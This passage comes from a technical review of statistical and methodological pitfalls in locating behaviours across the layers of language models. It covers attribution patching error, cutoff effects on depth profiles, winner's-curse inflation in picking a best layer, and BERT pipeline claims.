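The control has its own weaknesses. On contrastive tasks, the early layers of models like GPT-2 get almost no training signal. Scaling their updates up to the common size mostly amplifies noise, as Billa points out, so the negative slopes may be artefacts of the correction. A positive slope under equal steps is not conclusive either. Activations at a late layer also carry the effects of weight changes in all earlier layers, so change can build up towards the output even if no single layer is special. The experiment does show that the usual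 slope can depend heavily on the size of the updates. Equalizing the updates removed the slope entirely in Pythia-160m on next-token prediction.

### A shortcut with uneven errors

The gradient estimate that researchers use to avoid patching every component is called attribution patching. If a patch changes an activation a by an amount δ, and M is the output score that the researcher cares about, then:

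true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimated effect = gradient of M at a · δ

The estimate assumes that M changes linearly between the two activations. The error comes from the curvature of M, and to a first approximation it equals ½ δᵀHδ, where the matrix H describes how the gradient changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the curvature comes from the network downstream of the patched component, not from the component itself. The curvature of the whole downstream path was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

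The evidence is mixed on whether errors are worst in early layers, as we might expect given that these layers have the most network after them. When Pythia-410M had to pick the right name to finish a sentence, Zhang and Wang's measure of unreliability peaked in the middle layers (11 to 15 out of 24), which contain the heads that matter for the task. They also measured how quickly the curvature changes, which limits the error that remains after correcting for curvature. This rate fell steadily with depth in GPT-2, from 0.065 at the first layer to 0.0001 at the last, but stayed roughly flat in Gemma-2-2B. So no standard adjustment for depth would work across models.

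One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small had the 7th largest effect of the model's 144 heads when measured by real patching. Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so a study that ran real patches on only the top 20 would have missed it. Adding the second-order term ½ δᵀHδ, which takes one more backward pass, moved it up to 12th. The uncorrected estimate still recovered 95% of the 20 most important heads. Attribution patching is good enough to show roughly where a behaviour is, but it is poor evidence that a particular layer has no part in it.

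### Different scoring, different layers

Even with a perfect intervention, the choice of score can change which layers seem to matter. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the remaining model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Only removing the earliest layers did much harm when they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, but removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially when they had the model write out its answer.

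Song and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers are needed for multi-step reasoning and for staying coherent over long stretches. That may be right, but writing an answer is also a harsher test than multiple choice. If removing a layer gives the model a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, it will complete a 200-token answer without one only 13% of the time. The same damage might hardly affect a single comparison between four options. The deep layers could therefore have no special role in reasoning, and the results could instead reflect generation's greater sensitivity to small amounts of damage in any layer.

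This matters for the paper's larger claim that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deep ones. The main knowledge and retrieval tests used probabilities, while the main reasoning test, a set of school maths problems called GSM8K, used written answers. The task and the scoring method therefore changed together, and the MMLU results show that the scoring method alone can shift the profile deeper. MathQA, a set of maths problems scored by probabilities, is a partial check. The harm there reached into the middle layers, further than on a commonsense test with the same scoring, but not to the deep layers that stood out on GSM8K. Scoring the same knowledge and reasoning questions both ways would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the scoring method.

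### No effect, or no chance of seeing one

A flat stretch in a depth profile can mean that those layers don't matter or that the test couldn't detect their effect. Song and colleagues' retrieval test, which requires a model to return the value stored under a given key, illustrates the difference. Llama-3.1-8B did this almost perfectly. Removing one of its first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while removing later ones made almost no difference.

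Those late zeros are informative because accuracy had room to drop a lot, and the same test found large drops elsewhere. By contrast, a model that gets 30% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, would lose only 5 points if its ability were completely destroyed. With 500 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between two independent accuracies has a standard error of nearly 3. A sweep on this model could easily find no significant effect at any layer, including layers essential to its ability.

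When a model's accuracy starts near 100%, it can hide damage, because the model can become much less sure of the right answer and still rank it first. Song and colleagues suspected that Llama-3.1-8B was strong enough to hide a role for its middle layers, so they repeated the test on the older and weaker LLaMA-1 7B. This time accuracy also fell noticeably at layers 8 and 10. The two models may work differently, though, so this doesn't establish that the middle layers matter in Llama-3.1-8B. A better test would measure the probability Llama-3.1-8B gives the right answer, which can drop even when accuracy doesn't. Better still, researchers could plant effects of known size at each layer and find the smallest one the sweep detects there.

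## Cutoffs that turn a broad profile into a band

Most interpretability methods give every neuron or feature a score. There are usually too many scores to read individually, so researchers keep only the neurons or features above a chosen threshold and count how many remain at each layer. Thresholding can turn a broad profile across layers into a narrow one, even if the scores are equally accurate at every depth.

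### Three ways to draw the line

Researchers mostly use one of three kinds of cutoff:

- Fixed value: a neuron counts if its score exceeds the same number at every layer.
- Global top percentage: the researchers rank all neurons of the network together and keep, say, the highest 1%.
- Top-k per layer: they rank each layer separately and keep the same number, k, from each.

To see how these differ, take a network whose layers don't differ in content at all. Activations at every layer are normally distributed around zero, but their spread (the standard deviation) doubles from the first layer to the last. That is mild compared with the eightfold growth of the residual stream in GPT-2 XL. If t is the cutoff, σ(l) the spread at layer l and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, then:

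share of units that pass at layer l = 1 − Φ(t / σ(l))

If the cutoff t is three standard deviations from the mean in the first layer, 0.13% of units there pass. In the last layer, the same cutoff is only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so 6.7% pass, about fifty times as many.

Here are the expected counts for a network of five layers with 10,000 units each:

| Layer | Spread | Above the fixed value | In the global top 1% | In the layer's top 100 |
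|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 13 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 82 | 12 | 100 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 228 | 56 | 100 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 432 | 148 | 100 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 668 | 285 | 100 |

The global percentage cutoff does no better than the fixed value because it is also a fixed value, set after the researchers have seen the scores. It puts 86% of the selected units in the last two layers. Stricter cutoffs also narrow the profile. For the same activations, the last layer holds 34% of the units in the global top 10%, 57% of those in the top 1% and 74% of those in the top 0.1%.

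Counting a unit if it passes even once makes the numbers even larger. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) treats a neuron as important for a question if its activation passes a threshold on any token of the answer. This may be fine for comparing languages, which was the purpose of the paper. But in the five-layer network, with one threshold for all layers and 20 independent tokens, 2.7% of units would pass in the first layer and 75% in the last. A reader could easily conclude that most of the last layer is devoted to the question.

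The top-k column is flat, which happens to be right for this network, but it would be flat for any network because top-k selects the same number of units from every layer. Suppose that 300 units in layer 3 matter to some behaviour, and only 10 in each of the other layers. Even with a perfect ranking, the top 100 of each layer would miss 200 relevant units in layer 3 and include 90 irrelevant ones in every other layer. Top-k is a reasonable way to pick candidates for further study from each layer, but the counts can't support any claim about depth, including the claim that a behaviour is spread evenly.

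One compromise is to divide each activation by the typical spread of its layer before applying a fixed cutoff. In the five-layer network, 13 units then pass in every layer, and a layer with unusually many extreme activations for its spread would still stand out. But larger activations sometimes do have larger effects, and dividing by the spread removes that difference too. A safer option is to plot each layer's total score, computed without a cutoff, next to the count of units that pass.

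### Facts and grammar in the same top layers

In 2022, Dai and colleagues reported that they could trace a fact, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada, to a few MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. They found these mostly in the top layers of BERT, a Google model that fills in hidden words. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same search to look for something other than facts.

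The search first scores each neuron on each prompt. If w is the neuron's activation and P(v) is the probability of the right answer when the researchers set that activation to v, then:

score = w · ∫₀¹ P′(γw) dγ = P(w) − P(0)

In practice, researchers approximate the integral in steps, but the right-hand side shows that it measures how much probability the correct answer would lose if the neuron were silent.

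The researchers then apply two cutoffs. For each prompt, they keep neurons that score at least 20% as high as the top neuron. Of these, they keep the neurons that pass the first cutoff on at least 70% of the prompts for the same fact. They raise or lower the 70% in steps of five percentage points until between two and five neurons remain.

So the finding that a fact depends on two to five neurons is partly a result of the search method. The 20% rule can also narrow the depth profile. If the strongest neuron is in layer 10 and scores 0.05, the cutoff is 0.01. If forty neurons in layer 4 scored 0.005 each, their total would be four times the strongest neuron's score, but the search would drop them all.

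Niu and colleagues applied the search to grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, whose layers they number from 0 to 11, they found one neuron in layer 9 for plural words like "these" and one in layer 10 for singular words like "this". They also extended the search to other kinds of agreement and reproduced the original results for facts. In both cases, the vast majority of the selected neurons were in the top layers. Earlier studies had placed grammar lower in BERT than meaning.

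A researcher who ran the search only on facts would see a peak in the top layers and take it for a property of facts. Running the search on grammar as a control shows that the peak appears without any facts, so it can't be evidence that BERT has a special place for them.

It is less clear why the two profiles match. Niu and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may handle facts and grammar. Or the search may favour BERT's top layers whatever its target, perhaps because few later layers remain to alter the output of neurons there. The BERT results fit both explanations.

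Their results for GPT-2, which also has 12 layers, count against the simplest version of the second explanation. For one type of agreement between determiners and singular nouns, 11 of the 14 neurons they list are in the first layer. For agreement between singular subjects and verbs, all five neurons are in the last two layers. The search can therefore find early neurons, at least in GPT-2. Researchers could more easily judge whether it can do so in BERT by using a control that they know depends on early layers, ideally one they planted there.

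Silencing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, as expected, but silencing the selected neurons reversed BERT's choice between the right and the wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. Much of what decides the choice must be in neurons that the search dropped, and the depth of two neurons is weak evidence of where the dropped ones are.

The neurons selected for a fact may also change with the wording of the question. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran three search methods on differently worded questions about the same facts. For 77% of the facts in LLaMA3-8b, none of the three methods found a consistent set of neurons, because few neurons recurred from one wording to the next. This figure also depends on a cutoff, and was 70% with one derived from the data. For such facts, a search with a single wording would find the depth of the neurons for that wording,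 which may differ from the depth for another.

### A profile that survives a different rule

Neurons that specialize in one language have held up better. A common way to find them is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, apply it as follows:

1. Run text in each language through the model and record how often each MLP neuron is active, meaning that its activation is above zero.
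2. Divide the neuron's rates by their sum, so that they add up to 1 across languages.
3. Compute the entropy of these shares, −Σ p log p, which is low if the neuron is active mainly in one language.
4. Discard neurons that are rarely active in every language. To stay in, a neuron needs a rate above the 95th percentile of all rates in at least one language.
5. Keep the neurons with the lowest entropy, for example the bottom 1%.
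6. Assign each neuron to the languages in which its rate is above the 95th percentile.

For example, a neuron that is active on 30% of French tokens and on 1% of tokens in each of six other languages has an entropy of 0.75. A neuron that is equally active in all seven has the maximum, 1.95.

Tang and colleagues found these neurons mainly in the early and late layers, a U-shaped profile. Their method may have produced this shape, because it applies the same cutoffs to every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of activations above zero is also U-shaped, at 38% in layer 0, 16% in layer 17 and 48% in layer 31. Neurons in the early and late layers are therefore more likely to pass step 4, regardless of their function.

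*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares LAPE, which depends on whether activations are above zero, with a rule that uses each neuron's full distribution of activations in each language. The new rule measures the overlap between each pair of distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. It then splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least and keeps the neuron if the largest overlap between the groups is in the bottom 1% for the network. If one group is a single language, the neuron counts as specific to that language.

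The two rules selected largely different neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selected 4,587 and the new rule 2,972, of which only 989 were the same. LAPE missed most of the English neurons in particular, because about 70% of those found by the new rule have a negative average activation on English text. Yet the depth profiles are similar. These are the average numbers of neurons per layer:

| Model | Layers | LAPE | New rule |
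|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–3 | 37 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4–15 | 23 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16–25 | 153 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26–31 | 440 | 361 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0–4 | 98 | 54 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 5–16 | 9 | 3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 17–29 | 112 | 35 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 30–35 | 318 | 248 |

The two methods' profiles are alike even when the neurons they share are excluded. In Llama, the 3,598 neurons that only LAPE selected and the 1,983 that only the new rule selected are both sparsest in layers 4 to 15 and densest in the last six. However, the two groups differ in how much they affect predictions. The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average for the other languages. This damaged predictions in the target language almost three times as much for the neurons that only the new rule selected, although there were about half as many of them.

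The paper calls both profiles U-shaped, which fits SmolLM3 but only loosely fits Llama, where the first four layers are an eighth of the network and hold only 3% of LAPE's neurons. Gurgurov and colleagues also ran LAPE on Llama-3.1-8B, with 21 languages instead of seven and a different corpus. They report that neurons concentrate in layers 17 to 28, peaking at 27 and 28, with small bumps around layers 3–4 and 8–9, and they contrast this with the early-and-late pattern of previous work. But the 2026 counts for LAPE also peak at layers 27 and 28, with a small bump at layer 3. The two papers seem to have measured nearly the same profile and described it differently.

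This is fairly strong evidence that language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are concentrated in late layers. The new rule doesn't use the cutoff at zero, so the cutoff can't explain the result. Differences in spread can't explain it either, because stretching two distributions by the same factor doesn't change how much they overlap. The researchers also tried two distance measures that do depend on spread. These ranked the neurons with the largest variance first, as the five-layer example suggests, and the neurons they selected were roughly half as specific to their language.

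Both rules still keep a bottom percentage of the whole network and use the same type of activation on the same texts. A bias in any of these shared choices could affect both profiles, so the next test should change the global percentage, for instance by plotting the average overlap at each layer without selecting any neurons.

### How separate the modules look

A cutoff can also affect how specialized a network seems. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models use separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, as human brains use largely separate networks for them. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from these domains. For each task, they ranked all MLP neurons by attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the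 effect of patching each neuron, and kept the top 0.1%.

They then compared tasks by overlap, the number of neurons that two tasks share divided by the number that at least one of them uses. Tasks from the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average and tasks from different domains by 3.0%. To their credit, they repeated this with other cutoffs:

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
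|---|---|---|---|
| top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

The difference is statistically significant in every row, so the cutoff did not create it, but its size depends heavily on the cutoff. At the top 0.05%, the four domains appear to use almost separate sets of neurons, while at the top 5%, two tasks from different domains share nearly as many neurons as two from the same domain.

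Han and colleagues give two reasons for the falling ratio. The neurons with the highest scores are the most specialized, and a looser cutoff adds weaker ones that many tasks share. Part of the fall is also arithmetic, because larger sets from a limited pool overlap more by chance. The second reason probably explains less. Two random sets of 5% of the neurons would overlap by only 2.6%, and subtracting that from both figures in the last row raises the ratio from 1.4 to about 1.5. (Chance overlap would be somewhat higher if the selected neurons crowd into the same layers, as they do here.)

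The weaker neurons also matter to the models' answers. In Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers replaced the activations of one task's top neurons during another task. Replacing the top 0.05% lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points on tasks from the same domain and by about 1 point on tasks from other domains. Replacing the top 5% lowered it by 43 and 17 points, respectively. Replacing a hundred times as many neurons is bound to do more damage, but neurons outside the strictest cutoff clearly contribute, though less selectively.

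The paper also profiles neurons by depth, counting only the top 0.1%. Neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the middle and late layers, and only language neurons are also common in the early ones. Han and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy in which early layers parse the text and later layers reason about it. They did not repeat the profile with looser cutoffs, so reasoning neurons may be missing from the early layers only because their scores fall just below the cutoff.

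Uneven coverage of token positions could produce the same pattern. Han and colleagues compared two versions of each problem and scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt. In some of the language tasks, the last word is the one that differs, as in "Some customers know these" and "Some customers know this", so even the first layer receives different input there. In the arithmetic problems "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =", the last token is an equals sign both times. A neuron in an early layer can score highly at that position only if attention has already brought in the number that changed. Any work that early layers do on the numbers themselves happens at earlier tokens, where Han and colleagues didn't score neurons. Scoring every token would test this, and repeating the depth profile at the top 1% and 5% would need no new measurements.

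## Naming one best layer from a noisy curve

Researchers who measure every layer with an equally sensitive tool and no cutoff can still make a false localization claim by picking the layer with the highest score. Noise affects every score, and it has usually raised the highest one more than the others, which produces selection inflation.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, and a probe's true accuracy is 70% at every one of them. Researchers test each layer's probe on 200 items, which gives each measured accuracy a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. If κ(K) is the expected highest value among K independent draws from a standard normal distribution, then:

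expected best score = true score + κ(K) · standard error

For 32 layers, κ is 2.07, so the best layer will score about 77% on average and the worst about 63%. Researchers could therefore report a 13-point difference between layers that don't differ.

Real layers usually do differ, which reduces the bias. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case:

expected overstatement of the best = (1 − h²) · σ · κ(K)

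Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences. If the true accuracies of the 32 layers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the formula gives an overstatement of about 2 points, compared with almost 7 in the flat network. Simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026) show the same pattern. The bias is largest with small samples, noisy measurements and near-ties, when there is the least reason to name a best layer, and small when one candidate is clearly ahead.

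### Luck that looks like a bump

The example assumed independent errors, but researchers normally test all layers on the same items. If those 200 items happen to be hard, every layer's score drops together, and this shared drop doesn't affect which layer scores highest. If the errors at any two layers have a correlation of r, the inflation in the best score is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.75, the inflation halves and the expected best score is about 73%.

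Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, so their errors are more alike than those of distant layers. Suppose the correlation between errors is 0.9 for adjacent layers and falls by the same factor with each further layer. If layer 15 scores 6 points too high by chance, the expected error is 5.4 points at layers 14 and 16, 3.5 at layers 10 and 20, and 2.1 at layers 5 and 25. This plots as a smooth bump centred on layer 15. Most readers would trust the bump more than a single spike, although the neighbouring scores are high mostly because of the same chance error.

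### More candidates, higher best score

Since κ grows with the number of candidates, comparing the best of a large set with the best of a small one favours the large set. Suppose every candidate's true correlation with some target is zero, and the measured correlations have a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 33 candidates will then average about 0.21, and the best of 1,024 about 0.32.

The same thing can happen between layers. In Gemma Scope, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has about 25 times as many features as a typical layer. If the feature scores were all independent noise, the best score would be about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean at a typical layer and 5.0 at layer 12. Layer 12's real advantage is smaller because some of its features are near-duplicates.

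### The best of 1,024 heads

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, faced this problem when investigating whether Mistral-7B's internal arrangement of demographic groups matches how those groups differ in opinion. The model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each.

Robbani took 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu. For every pair of groups of the same type, Robbani measured the distance between their answers to Pew surveys and the distance between the model's activations for prompts describing them. The score of a location in the model is the rank correlation between these two sets of distances. Robbani scored all 1,024 heads, 33 locations in the residual stream and 32 MLP outputs.

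| Groups defined by | Best residual-stream score | Best head's score | Best head's layer | Head chosen on half the groups, scored on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.51 | 0.74 | 11 | 0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.61 | 0.68 | 14 | 0.58 |
| Religion and party | 0.26 | 0.60 | 11 | 0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.34 | 0.61 | 23 | 0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.40 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.30 |
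| Race and religion | 0.27 | 0.45 | 28 | 0.21 |

To find out how well the best head could do by luck alone, Robbani used a max-statistic permutation test:

1. Shuffle the group labels in the survey data, so that the survey distances no longer belong to the right groups.
2. Recompute the score of all 1,024 heads with this one shuffle.
3. Record only the highest score.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times.
5. Count how often the recorded score is at least as high as that of the real best head. That share is the p-value.

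Using one shuffle for all heads preserves the similarities between them. This baseline accounts for luck in the labels, while a network with random weights would show what the architecture produces without training. The best head in the shuffled data scored 0.21 to 0.32 on average, depending on the type of group, and the 95th percentile was 0.34 to 0.46. A head that scores 0.4 could therefore be noise, even though its p-value would be very low if calculated without accounting for the other 1,023 heads.

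The real best heads passed for all six types, with p-values of 0.0155 for race and religion, 0.0025 for race and ideology, and below 0.0005 for the rest. This shows that some heads carry a real signal, but the best head's score is still inflated, and the result doesn't show that the head is in the right layer.

Scoring the chosen head on held-out groups removes the inflation. Robbani repeatedly split the groups in half at random, chose the best head on one half and scored it on the other. The last column of the table gives the median score, which for race and religion was less than half the original.

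Robbani also chose heads using three wordings of the prompt and scored them on a fourth. This is a weaker check on whether the chosen heads scored well by luck, because the groups and their survey answers stay the same.

The splits also show that some of the layer numbers in the table are unreliable. For religion and party, the same head in layer 11 was best in 87 of 200 splits. For race and religion, no head was best in more than 22, so the choice of layer 28 in the last row is close to random. Averaging over all the heads in each quarter of the network involves no selection, and for race and religion these averages rise steadily, from 0.09 in the first quarter to 0.17 in the last. So there is some evidence that this information is stronger late in the network, but hardly any for layer 28 in particular. For race and party, the best head is in layer 23, but the averages for the second and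 third quarters are both 0.24.

The heads might also have beaten the residual stream because there were more of them to choose from. Robbani therefore added 1,024 random projections of the residual stream, each with as many dimensions as a head, and put all three sets through the same held-out selection. The projections scored within 0.03 of the residual stream for every type, despite having 31 times as many candidates. The heads scored higher than both. Their lead was clear for five types, but for education and income they scored only 0.54 to the residual stream's 0.51.

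Head 16 in layer 11 had significant scores for all six types, from 0.33 to 0.67. Robbani reports that it passed even a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of heads. But that test used 1,000 shuffles, which can't establish a p-value below about 0.001, and the correction requires one below 0.00005. Robbani first noticed the head because it kept appearing among the top ten for different types, so it was also not an independent choice.

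The max-statistic results resolve most of this. For five types, the head scores at least 0.47, above the 95th percentile for the best of all heads in shuffled data, so it would pass no matter how Robbani had found it. For race and religion, it scores 0.33 and would not pass.

Robbani found a similar head in Qwen3-8B, but in layer 33 of 36, so the two models seem to have this kind of head at different depths.

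### Three wrong layers

Robbani then used activation patching to test whether the model uses this information. The test replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in one layer with those for a different group and measured how far the model's predicted survey answers moved towards that group's real answers. It covered 12 pairs of groups per type, with 20 questions per pair.

According to Robbani, naming the layer with the largest average effect would have produced three wrong localizations:

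- For religion and party, layers 11 and 12 had the largest effects, but layer 8 passed the significance test and they did not.
- For race and religion, layers 7 and 10 moved the answers by 0.0030 and 0.0026 and failed, while layer 1 passed with a steadier 0.0010.
- For education and income, one layer had the largest effect in the whole study, but no layer passed.

Layers 8 and 1 may be wrong too. The test they passed treats all 240 questions as independent, although each set of 20 concerns the same two groups. Robbani's main test first averages the questions for each pair of groups. It then flips the signs of the 12 averages in every possible combination, in the same way at every layer, and records the highest-scoring layer each time. No layer passed this test for any type. For race and religion, the best layer changed from 1 to 8, and the p-value rose from 0.0005 to 0.12.

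One result did survive, because Robbani had fixed the layer in advance. For race and ideology, patching layer 11 gave a t-statistic of 3.22. As the best of 32 layers, that has a p-value of 0.066. But the earlier work on heads had already singled out layer 11, and for a layer chosen beforehand the same t-statistic has a p-value of 0.0020, low enough to pass a correction for the 12 tests of this kind. Researchers who can name a layer before the sweep need much less data to confirm it. (The failures elsewhere don't show that the model ignores the information, since patching one layer may leave copies in others.)

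### Eight possible peaks among ten layers

A sweep in Tai (2026), *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, shows that a small sample gives little information about where a peak is. Tai gave Qwen2.5-7B maths problems mixed with a misleading riddle, kept those the model now got wrong, and patched in activations from a run without the riddle. The recovery rate is the share of these problems the model then solved.

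Tai's main sweep of this case used 30 problems. All ten rates in a second sweep, run at higher numerical precision, are multiples of 1/30, so it almost certainly used 30 as well. On that basis the 95% intervals are:

| Layer | Problems recovered | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 13% | 5–30% |
| 6 | 7 | 23% | 12–41% |
| 10 | 4 | 13% | 5–30% |
| 14 | 8 | 27% | 14–44% |
| 18 | 10 | 33% | 19–51% |
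| 20 | 14 | 47% | 30–64% |
| 22 | 12 | 40% | 25–58% |
| 24 | 7 | 23% | 12–41% |
| 26 | 9 | 30% | 17–48% |
| 27 | 12 | 40% | 25–58% |

Layer 20 beat layers 22 and 27 by two problems. If we treat the rates as independent and compare each layer with layer 20 at the usual 5% level, only layers 2 and 10 are significantly lower. Any of the other eight, which range from layer 6 to layer 27, could be the true peak, though layers 6 and 24 are close to being significantly lower. Comparing the layers problem by problem might exclude a few more. Even if all ten layers had the same true rate of 29%, the best one would score about 42% on average.

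In the main sweep, which used a model with weights compressed to four bits, the recovery rate peaked at 60% at layer 26. In the second sweep, the rate at that layer was only 30%. When Tai retested layer 26 in the original setting on 100 problems, the rate was 47% in one run and 40% in another, so selecting the highest-scoring layer probably inflated the original 60%.

For this reason, Tai draws conclusions about bands of layers and supports them with two checks. The first shuffles each problem's results among the layers, which preserves the problem's difficulty, and recomputes the gap between the best and worst layer. In three of six cases, fewer than one shuffle in a thousand produced a gap as large as the real one. This result shows that the layers differ, but it doesn't identify the best one.

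For the other check, Tai split the problems in half 5,000 times, selected the layers with a recovery rate of at least 30% on one half, and compared them with the remaining layers on the other half. In the same three cases, the selected layers' recovery rate was 18 to 45 points higher on average. But the best layer was the same in both halves in only 33%, 0% and 49% of splits. These data support a claim about a band of layers much better than a claim about one layer.

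### One number for a whole curve

Researchers can reduce a depth profile to a single number by taking its peak or the first layer above a cutoff. They use the first layer above a cutoff to say when information becomes available. To guard against flukes, they may require several consecutive layers above the cutoff, but that works poorly if the noise in neighbouring layers is correlated.

Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, tested such a rule on simulated data with 65 stages and a weak signal that began at stage 20. With independent noise, requiring three stages in a row put the start two stages late. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring stages, the same rule put the start at stage 1. Requiring five in a row put it at stage 20, but the interval around that estimate was 22 stages wide.

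They also tried both rules on shuffled data from Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules bound to them. The three-layer rule gave false positives in 12–17% of cases and the five-layer rule in 4–7%, close to the intended 5%. This is better evidence for the five-layer rule than one simulated curve.

On the real data, the signal was above the cutoff at all 48 layers for every class of protein compared. The first layer above the cutoff was therefore the first of the 48 for every class, so it couldn't distinguish between the classes.

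A third summary is the centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance. If a task depends equally on layers 2 and 22, its centre is layer 12, which may have no role in it. A task that depends equally on all layers from 0 to 24 also has its centre at 12. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) point out in *What's so special about BERT's layers?* that the centre matches the peak only if the distribution is roughly normal.

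### Does BERT follow the classical pipeline?

Older language software often labelled parts of speech first, then worked out the grammar, then identified who did what to whom, and finally identified which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that BERT's layers follow the same order.

They trained probes for eight tasks on the 24-layer version of BERT and summarized each task in two ways. For the centre of gravity, a probe read a weighted mixture of all layers and learned the weights. For the expected layer, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the gain in score, Δ(l), from adding layer l:

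expected layer = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, checked how well the expected layer and the centre of gravity match the order of the pipeline. The correlation was 0.93 for the expected layer but only 0.32 for the centre of gravity, which is not significant with eight tasks (p = 0.44).

A higher expected layer can also mean that a task's gains are more spread out, rather than that the task happens later. Suppose 60% of a task's gain comes at layer 1 and the rest is spread evenly over all 24 layers. Its expected layer is 5.6. If only 20% comes at layer 1, the expected layer rises to 10.2, although the peak is still at layer 1. In the actual results, every task's gain was largest somewhere in the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks it was largest in the first. The tasks at the end of the pipeline had more evenly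 spread gains, as Tenney and colleagues noted. They described the layer weights for two of the semantic tasks as close to uniform.

Another 2019 study, by Jawahar and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion from peaks in the 12-layer BERT. They placed surface information such as sentence length in the bottom layers, grammar in the middle and meaning at the top. In their data, the surface tasks peak at layers 3 and 4, the grammar tasks at 6, 7 and 9, and the meaning tasks at 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12. The surface tasks clearly peak in earlier layers, but the grammar and meaning peaks largely overlap. Some peaks also barely exceed the scores at other layers. For recognizing the tense of a sentence, layers 6 and 11 differ by 0.3 percentage points.

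Niu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a new probe and 20 random seeds, and again could separate only the surface tasks. They call the evidence for the pipeline "at best, inconclusive", and note that it fits equally well with the model processing grammar and meaning in parallel across layers. This doesn't refute the pipeline, but it removes the support for a neat sequence.

de Vries and colleagues found roughly the pipeline order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, but also looked at individual words. They trained separate probes on all 13 levels of both models, including the input embeddings, to label parts of speech. For 85% of the words, all 26 probes were right. The peak for this task therefore reflects only the other 15% of words, and says nothing about where the model represents the part of speech of most words.

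Researchers disagree about how settled it is that language models encode grammar before meaning. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) calls this order an "emergent consensus" and partially confirms it, while Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, describe the idea as heavily contested. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 56 probing studies that report where grammatical information is strongest. The studies most often named the middle layers, but they usually describe the information there as stronger, not as absent elsewhere. That comparison between layers is easier to defend than the claim that models process language in a pipeline of separate stages.

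Liu and colleagues offer new evidence for the pipeline without using probes. They study "magnets", tokens whose direction predicts the lengths of the other tokens' vectors. Deleting the strong magnets from BERT's early layers lowered its accuracy at labelling parts of speech from 91% to below 10% but spared its ability to judge sentiment. Deleting them from the late layers did the reverse. However, the magnets they deleted from the early layers were of one type, mostly words like "the", and those they deleted from the late layers were of the opposite type, so the difference may come partly from which words they removed. They also left the middle layers alone because these have few strong magnets, so they didn't test the layers where most probing studies find grammar.

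## Patching several layers at once: the case of factual recall

When patching single layers has little effect, researchers may patch several neighbouring layers together and plot the result at the middle of the group. The best-known claim from this method is about where a language model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced facts such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle through the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall a fact while the model processes the last token of its subject, here the "le" at the end of "Needle". According to *But is it really in Rome*, a LessWrong post about the paper's limitations, few papers have influenced alignment researchers as much.

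### Damage the input, then repair it

Meng and colleagues call their method causal tracing. It is a form of activation patching with three runs:

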